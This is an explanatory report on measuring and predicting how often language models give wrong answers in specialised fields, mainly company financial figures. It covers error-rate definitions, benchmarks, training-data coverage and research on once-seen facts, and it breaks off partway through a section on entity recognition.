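# Judging the reliability of language model answers in specialised fields, with finance as the main case

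## What counts as a wrong answer, and how error rates are calculated

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It picks up many facts from the web pages, books and other documents it is trained on, and people now use such models to look up company figures, explain legal terms and answer medical questions. A model may be right about nearly everything in one subject and often wrong in another, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Anyone who wants to rely on a model in a specialised field has to estimate how often it will be wrong there, which means first deciding what a wrong answer is and how to count it. Finance is a good main case because public companies must publish reports that anyone can use to check an answer.

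### How a model stores facts

In training, the program predicts the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model retains the documents only as a pattern in these parameters. Nobody enters facts individually, and the model has no collection of texts to search.

Earlier research places much of a language model's factual knowledge in blocks of the network called multilayer perceptrons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat such a block as a store of keys and values, both lists of numbers. A key might stand for "capital of France" and its value for "Paris". The network scores every candidate value against the block's output and picks the highest, so the block holds a fact if the right value outscores all the others. The lead over the closest rival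 is the margin. Other parts of the network produce the key, with slight noise. In experiments with small networks, a block with margins barely above zero held every fact, but the network recalled fewer of them until the margins grew. Because the network picks the best match even when it is poor, a failed lookup can return a different value, such as another year's revenue, where a database would return a blank.

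How well a model learns a fact depends on the fact's coverage, meaning how often and in how many different forms it appears in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast country capitals, which appear repeatedly in training text and which models rarely get wrong, with birthdays, many of which appear once or never. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model can memorise a fact and still fail every question about it unless the training text also states the fact in other ways, such as by paraphrase or translation.

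In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught two small models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on the same sentence in two fixed formats, the models could often restate a fact but not use it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when any answer containing the fact counted as correct than when they had to answer the question properly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap fell to 3 or 4 points. The facts were added to small models that had already been trained, so the numbers may not carry over to the original training of a large one, but the direction agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result. It also suggests why a large company's revenue, which appears in filings, news stories and analysts' notes, should be easier to recall than a figure that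 appears in only one table of one report.

Familiarity is how well a model has learned a field's facts, terms and formats in training, and it depends mainly on coverage. A model may know American annual reports well but have little familiarity with Indian ones, which often give amounts in crores (one crore is ten million).

### Errors against the world and errors against a document

A model must answer a closed-book question from memory alone, while for an open-book question it can use documents, search or other tools. The same question can be asked either way. For example, a user might ask for the revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, for the year of its 2022 annual report. Without documents, a model might give the previous year's figure, or one that matches no year. This is an error against the facts of the world, and detecting it requires an outside source.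 If the user supplies the page with the revenue table, the amounts are in crores (one crore is 10 million), so a model that copies the right number but labels it "million" understates revenue tenfold. This is an error against the supplied document, and anyone with the page can spot it.

Models do make mistakes with tables of this sort. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave 20 models the Tata question and extracts from the report. Eight answered wrongly, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both since superseded, while three of the Chinese models answered correctly. Spörer suggests that the Chinese models may have had better coverage of Asian financial documents. A single question is weak evidence for that, and in the same test the models ranked in broadly the same order on American and non-American reports.

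Both mistakes about Tata are hallucinations in the broad sense, which covers specific statements by a model that are false or that the supplied text does not support. A statement can meet one of these standards and fail the other. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly says who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds a date for the manuscript that may be true but is missing from the source. A model can also faithfully repeat a revenue figure from a filing that the company has since corrected.

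Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination and do not use the usual labels consistently. An "intrinsic" hallucination generally contradicts the supplied text, but "extrinsic" has no settled meaning. Alansari and Luqman apply it to additions that the source cannot confirm. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies it to output that is inconsistent with the training data, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes contradictions of either the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* also excludes out-of-date answers. If a model's training text ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is wrong after the 2024 Games in Paris, but *HalluLens* does not class it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. This distinction helps a developer decide what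 to repair, but a measure of reliability has to count out-of-date answers as errors because a stale revenue figure does an analyst as much damage as an invented one.

Spörer defines hallucination even more narrowly. If a model takes a number from the document but attaches it to the wrong label or year, he counts that as an error but not as a hallucination. This has a large effect on the results. Excluding failed document searches, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 0.08% and an accuracy of 76.6% in his test, so nearly a quarter of its answers fell short, but almost nothing in them counted as a hallucination.

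Declining to answer can be a mistake when the model has been given documents that contain the answer. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test built on conversations about Korean finance, has one class for these refusals and another for cases where the model answers a question that the documents do not answer. It separates both from answers that contradict the documents and answers that the documents cannot confirm.

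### Which finance questions have a checkable answer

People ask about definitions, company figures, rules, calculations from filings, and matters of judgement. Answers about definitions and rules can be checked against textbooks, statutes and regulators' guidance. For example, the answer to "Which report must a listed American company file every year?" is the 10-K. A question about a rule needs to specify a country and a date, because rules differ between countries and change over time. Definitions can be graded reliably if the term is standard. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) has a textbook definition, but the meaning of "adjusted EBITDA" depends on what the company chose to adjust.

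Figures and other plain facts about a company are often the easiest answers to grade, but they can be checked only if the question makes clear which fact is meant. All 20 models Spörer tested correctly gave Toyota's legal form from its 2021 report. Only two gave the expected answer about Unilever's business segments. The answer key listed five strategic growth areas, such as skin care and plant-based foods, but the extracts also contained the three segments under which Unilever reports its results. Spörer treats this as the models failing to tell the two apart. One could also argue that the three reporting segments are the better answer to the question, which would put the key partly at fault.

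Calculations from filings, such as revenue growth between two years, have one right answer once the inputs and the formula are fixed. There are more ways to get them wrong, because a model can pick the wrong line or year before it does any arithmetic. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of this type, FinQA, in which experts wrote questions and answers that require numerical reasoning over the earnings reports of large American companies. It also lists FiQA, whose questions ask for opinions. Two competent analysts may disagree about whether a share is cheap or a business depends too much on borrowing, so no answer key can settle such questions, although a grader can still check the figures that an answer cites.

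FinanceBench, a set of questions about public company filings, includes some questions with checkable answers and others with debatable ones. *AgenticRAG* (2026) distinguishes between questions about particular line items or ratios, which have a single unambiguous answer, and questions that need deeper financial reasoning, such as what drove a change in margins. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorts 141 of the published questions by difficulty. Of these, 53 ask for a single data point, 18 for a comparison of a few data points, and 55 for a calculation. Only two ask for the main factors behind a change. A good score on FinanceBench is therefore mainly evidence that a model can find and calculate figures, and only weak evidence that it can explain why they changed.

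### Four rates from one set of answers

A grader with an answer key can sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The grader needs rules for this sorting. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a test of short factual questions, counts a wrong name as incorrect even when the model adds that it is not sure, and counts advice to look the answer up online as "not attempted".

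Suppose a model receives 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 60%, and the share wrong is 20%. The error rate when answering excludes the declined questions, so it is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The hallucination rate among misses excludes the right answers but includes the declined questions, so it is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

The table compares these with two real models on SimpleQA. The raw counts come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article published with the research paper of the same name. R, W and D are the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers.

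| Rate | Formula | Worked example | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R / (R + W + D) | 60% | 22% | 24% |
| Share wrong | W / (R + W + D) | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate when answering | W / (R + W) | 25% | 54% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate among misses | W / (W + D) | 50% | 33% | 99% |

The model o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. It declined 1% of the questions while the other model declined 52%, and a declined question lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does.

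The share wrong estimates how many false answers a model will give to a thousand questions, while the error rate when answering estimates the chance that a particular answer is false. The hallucination rate among misses measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to produce the right one, but not how often it fails. A model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong and none declined would have a rate among misses of 100%, double the figure in the worked example, despite making half as many errors.

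Published work calls all three rates the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's article uses the term for the share wrong. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of the breadth and depth of a model's knowledge, has two hallucination rates, one of which leaves abstentions out of the denominator and is therefore an error rate when answering. The AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the rate among misses, but adds partly correct answers to the denominator. The model in the worked example could therefore have a published hallucination rate of 20%, 25% or 50%. Spörer's rate differs from all three because it counts unsupported claims.

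Whether a model declines at the right moments depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 75% confidence for each answer in a set, three quarters of them are correct. OpenAI measured confidence on SimpleQA in two ways, by asking for a percentage with each answer and by repeating the same question 100 times to see how often the same answer came back. The 2024 models stated percentages well above their actual accuracy. A model can be well calibrated without much knowledge. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

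### General and field-specific benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed method of grading, used to compare models. A general benchmark covers many subjects. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 questions on topics from science and technology to television and video games. A model can score well overall on such a benchmark and still do poorly in one subject.

A field-specific benchmark takes its questions from work that people in the field do, and uses the field's documents and standards of correctness. Spörer's test has 2,967 questions on 495 annual reports from 22 countries, some of them more than 700 pages long. Its six question types come from research into what stock analysts most often ask. The grading allows for rounding, and an answer about key financial metrics must give at least 60% of the metrics in the reference answer, including headline figures such as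 revenue and net income. The test covers a small part of the field, since the same line of research identified 169 types of analysts' question, but it does test models on the field's own documents. Eight models got Tata's revenue wrong with extracts from the report available to them, which SimpleQA could not have revealed because it supplies no documents.

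## Predicting where a model will lack knowledge

A user can estimate how well a model's training text covers a field before asking it anything. If coverage determines what the model can recall, the user can also predict roughly where its closed-book answers will fail. Researchers have tested this link on general trivia, invented biographies, clinical facts and court cases. For company figures, it remains a reasonable inference.

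### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on a question with the number of training documents relevant to it. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, using software that matches names in a text to entries in a database. The collections included the training text for two families of openly published models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

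The rule is crude, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions and found that a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of such documents. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

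Counting mentions of the subject alone worked less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject was unrelated to accuracy. For finance, this suggests that a company's fame is a poor guide to whether a model knows its less-quoted figures. Even if a company appears on millions of pages, a model may not know its pension deficit if only a handful of those pages give it.

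Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues gave human annotators the background text, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test the effect of document counts more directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the text, which left the second model slightly worse overall. This may explain a little of the fall but is unlikely to explain most of it, so the experiment is good evidence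 that having more relevant documents in the training text improves a model's recall.

Some facts are rare even within a specialised literature. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) collected about 102,000 clinical facts, each linking two terms, such as a disease and its treatment. In about 85% of them, the two terms appear together in fewer than ten documents in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was 23% less accurate on these facts, in relative terms, than on facts with at least 1,000 documents. Rare facts were also more likely to have several correct answers, as when one disease has links to many others, and Yi and colleagues consider this a key reason for the poor results. The number of documents therefore does not fully explain the lower accuracy, but training on the field's own papers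 still left the model's knowledge of it uneven.

### What larger models, longer reasoning and retrieval change

Larger models are better at recalling rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM models of up to 176 billion parameters on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and found that each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Extending this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match people or a strong specialised system, although their introduction gives the figure as a quadrillion (10^15). The estimate is mainly of historical interest, because it assumes models trained as BLOOM was, and developers have since changed both the training text and the methods.

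Recall of rare facts is still linked closely enough to model size that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the number of parameters in models whose makers do not publish it. The paper also cites work showing that models lose some facts in later stages of training, so a newer model of the same size may not recall more.

Collecting more web text helps less than one might expect. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same trivia questions across their five collections and found rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Facts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others, even though different teams had gathered the text in different ways.

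Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that extra reasoning did not effectively improve answers that depend on recall. If no general pattern points to the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, more computation can only use information already in the model's parameters. Reasoning should still help when the model can work out the answer from facts it has learned, such as a profit margin from profit and revenue.

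Retrieval, which means finding relevant text and giving it to the model with the question, makes the biggest difference. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models went from doing worse on rare facts than on common ones to doing slightly better. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, although it was somewhat worse at finding them. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents from the model's own training text. The system greatly improved answers to questions with few related documents. In those cases the training text contained the information, but the model could not reproduce it from memory.

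### Why a model can miss a small field altogether

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that accuracy can drop abruptly as coverage falls, whereas the trivia results suggest a gradual decline. They invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, so a model could get these facts right only by memorising them. They wrote the biographies in varied wording, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained models of different sizes on the mixture.

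One experiment trained a very small model, with 70 million parameters, on text that included 320,000 biographies. The model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy began to climb only when their share exceeded 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy when the share was 30% and 80% accuracy when it was 40%.

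Longer training did not help at low shares. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model 16 times longer, showing it each biography about 3,000 times, and the larger model 4 times longer, showing it each biography about 200 times. Both still recalled almost nothing. Model size had a similar threshold. With the share fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose quickly to more than 60% past a certain size.

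Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces its prediction errors most. Space that holds one person's birth city improves predictions only when that person comes up, while the same space spent on general patterns of web text improves predictions constantly. As a model grows, however, the remaining patterns in web text become less and less valuable, and at some point the biographies are worth storing. In the theory, this happens when

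r × p > (1 − r) × A × α × M^−(α+1)

Here r is the biographies' share of the text, p is how often each fact appears within that share, and M is the model's capacity. The constants A and α describe how quickly predictions of web text improve with capacity. The left side is the gain from storing a little more about the biographies, and the right side is the gain from storing a little more about everything else. When r is small, r × p is the fact's frequency in the whole training text, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

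To test this, the researchers trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared with different frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.15, against a predicted 1.28. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also tested three families of published models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on questions drawn from Wikipedia's companion database. They used page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appears on the web. Within each family, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects.

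More surprisingly, a model that had recalled almost none of the biographies began to learn when the researchers removed some and repeated the rest more often. Accuracy was 24% when they kept a quarter of the biographies and 40% when they kept 56%, but fell back to near zero when they kept 62.5%. This supports the same explanation. When too many facts shared the same amount of text, each appeared too rarely for the model to learn it.

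The shares in these experiments do not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger, and a real field is less uniform than a set of invented biographies. Gu and colleagues note that different kinds of real knowledge probably have different thresholds, which would blur the sudden jump for a field as a whole, though they still expect a threshold for each fact. The amounts of text involved are also small. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented model.

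A small field with a few often repeated facts may therefore be easier for a model than a larger one whose text is spread over millions of separate figures. Company reporting seems closer to the larger field. Annual reports share a vocabulary and a layout, but most of their numbers apply to only one company and one year. A model could plausibly learn to write a convincing note on lease obligations without learning any particular company's obligations.

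### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how many false statements base models make because of gaps in their training text. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. Some of these facts never appear in the training text, and a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how often new text will contain one. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list. About a fifth of the next sightings should then be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, if a fifth of the statements in the training text give a fact that appears there exactly once, about a fifth of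 the statements in new text should give a fact that the training text lacks.

A calibrated base model produces statements about as often as its training text suggests they occur, so it should produce unfamiliar facts about as often as they appear in new text. But it has no basis for distinguishing true unfamiliar statements from false ones, which are far more numerous. For example, each person has one real birthday and 364 possible wrong ones, so nearly all the unfamiliar birthdays the model produces will be false.

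For n training documents, with a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala obtain

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n

In 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to questions and may reply "I don't know". Their version is

share wrong ≥ S/N − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

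N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response. S is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The miscalibration term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its high-probability responses and the total probability of those same responses in the training text.

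Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the once-seen rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model must then give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. With a δ of 5 points, the minimum drops to 13%. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on only 1 million statements with the same once-seen rate, the third term would be much larger and the minimum would be about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve a rate of about 20% in the first case, so the limit is nearly exact for large collections of text.

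The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the other 80 million statements concern 10 million people, with eight mentions each, then 20 million of the 30 million people, or two thirds, appear only once. The result is also an average that weights questions by how often they come up in the training text, where famous people dominate. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher rate.

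The proof assumes idealised conditions in which the training text contains no errors, its examples are independent samples from a world that does not change, and no missing fact is much easier to guess than the others. The 2024 version also allows at most one fact per document. Errors in real training text would tend to increase a model's false statements, while predictable facts would reduce them. Company figures are partly predictable, because last year's revenue narrows the range for this year's, but a model that has to guess the exact number may produce a wrong figure that is close enough to look right.

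This limit does not cover facts that appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala give the example of academic references, most of which appear in several places, such as indexes and authors' web pages, so their proof gives no reason to expect a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. Experiments by Gu and colleagues show how that could happen, because their models failed to learn some facts that appeared hundreds of times in training. The once-seen rate is therefore a minimum, and a model may have far larger gaps. The limit also applies separately to each type of fact. In finance, it is probably low for the revenue of large companies and higher for figures that appear only in the notes to a single filing.

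A model can also escape the limit by declining to answer, but it then loses calibration. If 5% of the responses in the training text are "I don't know" and the model gives that reply every time, δ is 95 percentage points and the minimum falls below zero. The model is never wrong, but it predicts its training text badly, and ordinary text training would push it back towards giving dates. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful exception, a program that looks up a fixed list of answers, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says that it does not know. Later training can move an assistant in this direction because it need not preserve calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning. The proof therefore explains why base models produce false statements, but not why a finished assistant answers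 when it could decline.

### Experiments with once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained many very simple models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, on film facts that each gave an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the once-seen rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which lowers the theoretical minimum share of false statements and helps explain why the actual share rose no higher.

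They then further trained four small transformer models, the type of network behind modern language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Once-seen rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower rates learned faster and made fewer false statements.

The researchers also made the models overconfident on purpose by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In one model, with a once-seen rate of about 28%, false statements in freely generated text fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. In two other models, repetition at the start of training reduced false statements by 8 to 10%, but repetition at the end increased them. The experiment supports the theory's implication that worse calibration can mean fewer false statements, but the effect depends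 on the model and the timing, and repetition could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the inequality as a guide to the direction of the relationship. The same approach is sensible for finance. The once-seen rate can help users identify which types of figure may be riskier, but they cannot use it to predict that a given assistant will be wrong 18% of the time.

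### American case law as a test

Law is a good place to test this account outside the laboratory, because courts have a clear hierarchy and there are records of how often later cases cite earlier ones. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models more than 800,000 closed-book questions about a random sample of American federal cases, 5,000 from each of the three levels of court. Some questions were about simple facts, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Others were about whether two cases agreed or what a case had decided.

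Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers' summary of an early version of *Large Legal Fictions*, gives hallucination rates of 69 to 88% for three models. The paper's preprint abstract assigns 69% to ChatGPT 3.5 and 88% to Llama 2. The final version added GPT-4, at 58%. All these models are long out of date, so their rates are little guide to how often current models hallucinate. Each rate is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. Abstentions count towards the total but not as errors, though the models rarely abstained.

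The differences between cases are more useful than the overall rates. Models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court, more about the courts of appeals and the most about the district courts, where most cases begin. Part of this pattern comes from the number of possible answers rather than from coverage. When a model has to name the court behind a decision, the citation in the question reveals the court's level, which leaves one possibility for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts.

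That problem does not arise within the Supreme Court's own cases, where the pattern was similar. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by prominence, using a score that is high when other much-cited cases cite them. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and for three of the four models they dropped steeply above about the 90th percentile. They were least common for cases from 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest ones. Stanford HAI suggests that prominent cases may have better coverage because people cite and discuss them more. This would also fit the errors on new cases, which have had little time to attract discussion. But the researchers did not count training documents, so the evidence is indirect.

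However, what specialists consider important is evidently an imperfect guide to what a model can recall. Among the courts of appeals, models did well on the circuits that include New York and California and badly on those in the middle of the country, as one might expect. But they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Dahl and colleagues do not explain this result.

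Every model's confidence was higher than its accuracy, and the difference was larger for lower courts. The researchers measured confidence by repeating questions, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for Google's PaLM 2. Models were also more likely to accept a false premise in a question about a lower court, such as one asking for details of a dissent that the judge never wrote.

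### Which financial facts are likely to have thin coverage

No study described here counts how often company figures appear in training text. The table applies findings on trivia, biographies and court cases to finance, so its entries are predictions for a user to test.

| Feature of the question | Probably better coverage | Probably thinner coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Large listed companies that often appear in the news | Small, private or newly listed companies, and subsidiaries |
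| Figure | Revenue, net income and other headline numbers | Segment results, pension deficits, lease obligations and other details from the notes |
| Year | Years that journalists and later reports have discussed at length | The last year before training ended, and years before companies routinely published online |
| Country | The United States and other countries with many free reports in English | Countries whose reports are mostly in other languages or hard to obtain |
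| Rule | National laws and widely used accounting standards | Local rules, regulators' circulars and recent amendments |

The type of figure may matter as much as the company, and a model can be even less likely to know a figure when coverage is thin for several reasons. A small Polish manufacturer's pension deficit for 2009 is a detailed figure from an older year for an obscure company, so a model probably won't recall it, even if it answers general questions about Polish accounting well.

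Questions about years and rules carry a further risk, because the training text may cover an old answer better than the current one. A tax threshold that applied for ten years will appear in many more documents than the one that replaced it last spring. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research in which popular knowledge suppressed less popular knowledge, and this effect would make a model more likely to give the old threshold. The same problem arises when a company restates its accounts, if the original figure received more publicity than the correction. The training text does not cover events after its cutoff date.

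A user who wants more than a guess can follow Kandpal and colleagues and count the documents in an open collection of web text that contain both the company's name and the figure. The search has to allow for different ways of writing a number, such as "$1.2 billion" and "1,200 million". Their five collections agreed closely, which suggests that an open collection can stand in for a secret one, at least for general trivia. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of 32 models on little-known facts, relies on this kind of substitute but warns that a particular model may have been trained on a different mix of text. Wikipedia page views are quicker to check, but they only measure interest in the company, not how often the figure appears.

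Such counts predict where a model will lack an answer, but not necessarily where it will give a wrong one. A model may decline to answer a question about a company that rarely appeared in its training data, and models have sometimes answered wrongly more often about large companies than about small ones.

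## Predicting where a model will answer although it does not know

A model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one but responds anyway. Its familiarity with the subject affects both whether it knows the answer and whether it responds. Research on the revenue of American companies shows how these two effects combine, and studies of models' internal signals suggest why a model answers some questions and declines others.

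### Revenue questions about 17,621 companies

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 197,011 annual revenue figures from a commercial database. The figures cover 17,621 companies listed on American exchanges between 1980 and 2022, including some that later went bankrupt or private. For each figure, the researchers asked a plain closed-book question about the company's revenue in that financial year. Four models answered the full set: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. All four are now old, so the patterns in their answers are more useful than the exact rates.

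A program extracted the number from each response. An answer less than 10% away from the true revenue counted as right, any other number counted as a hallucination, and a response without a number counted as no answer. The tolerance is fairly generous, since last year's revenue would count as right for a company growing at 5% a year. But when the researchers changed it to 5% or 20% for GPT-4o, the link between company size and accuracy stayed about the same.

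Llama-3-70B gave the right revenue for 54.17% of companies in 2017, but for only 6.32% in 1995. Companies' filings have been freely available online since 1995, so public access alone does not explain the difference. The changing mix of companies does not explain it either, because the trend also appeared among 430 companies with figures for all 43 years. Shah and colleagues do not explain why accuracy dipped again for 2021 and 2022.

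To study company size, they used logistic regression, which relates a characteristic to the odds of an outcome. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(odds) = α + β × log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year

Market value is the total value of a company's shares. With the adjustment, the regression compares companies within the same year, and β is the change in the log odds when market value rises tenfold. For Llama-3-70B, β was 1.0091 for a right answer and 0.1914 for a wrong one. A tenfold rise in market value therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.74 (e^1.0091) and the odds of a wrong answer by 1.21 (e^0.1914). If a model started with 20% right and 30% wrong, such a rise would take it to about 41% right and 34% wrong.

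The table gives the odds ratios for all four models, calculated from the coefficients that Shah and colleagues report.

| Model | Odds of a right answer, per tenfold rise in market value | Odds of a wrong answer, per tenfold rise in market value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | × 2.87 | × 1.83 |
| Llama-3-70B | × 2.74 | × 1.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.63 | × 1.69 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.51 | × 1.10 |

Wrong answers were more common for larger companies in every case, but the effect was much weaker in the two larger models. For GPT-4o, the odds of a wrong answer rose by only about 10%. Shah and colleagues report similar results for GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on a sample of 8,600 questions.

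They also found higher hallucination rates for years with higher accuracy. This evidence is weaker because their yearly rate is the share of misses that are hallucinations, which can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. The regressions on market value avoid this problem because they are based on wrong answers among all questions.

### How a model can know more and be wrong more often

This seemingly paradoxical result follows from how often the models gave an answer at all. The invented counts below show the arithmetic, with 100 questions for each group of companies.

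| | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Unanswered | 65 | 10 |
| Share wrong | 30% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate among misses | 32% | 80% |
| Error rate when answering | 86% | 44% |

The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is the share it answers multiplied by its error rate on those answers. For small companies that is 35% × 86%, or 30%, and for large companies it is 90% × 44%, or 40%. Familiarity with a company makes the model answer more often and more reliably. In this example the first effect is stronger, so the model gives more wrong answers about large companies.

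An analyst who receives a revenue figure for a small company should trust it less than one for a large company, because the error rate when answering is nearly twice as high for small companies. Someone who asks about every company on a list should still expect more wrong figures for the large ones. The real data probably follow the same pattern. Llama-3-70B's odds ratios imply that right answers increase faster than wrong ones as companies get larger, at least while accuracy is below about 70%, so the error rate when answering should fall.

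The share of questions answered wrongly cannot keep rising with familiarity. If a model answered 98 of 100 questions about the largest companies and got 5% of those answers wrong, it would give only about five wrong answers. Wrong answers should therefore be most common at some middle level of familiarity, where a model usually answers but often lacks the fact. The regressions cannot show where that level is, because they fit a single slope, so the estimated share can only rise or only fall as familiarity increases.

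A smaller experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that company size also affects a model's judgements. They asked GPT-4o to recall the revenues of 2,751 companies and forecast the next figure. It then had to recommend buying or selling the share, or decline because it did not know the company well enough. A tenfold rise in market value lowered the odds of declining by about 6% and raised the odds of a "buy" by about 8%. These effects are small, and the experiment covered only one year.

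### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

How readily a model answers may depend on recognition, an internal signal that it has seen a name before. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

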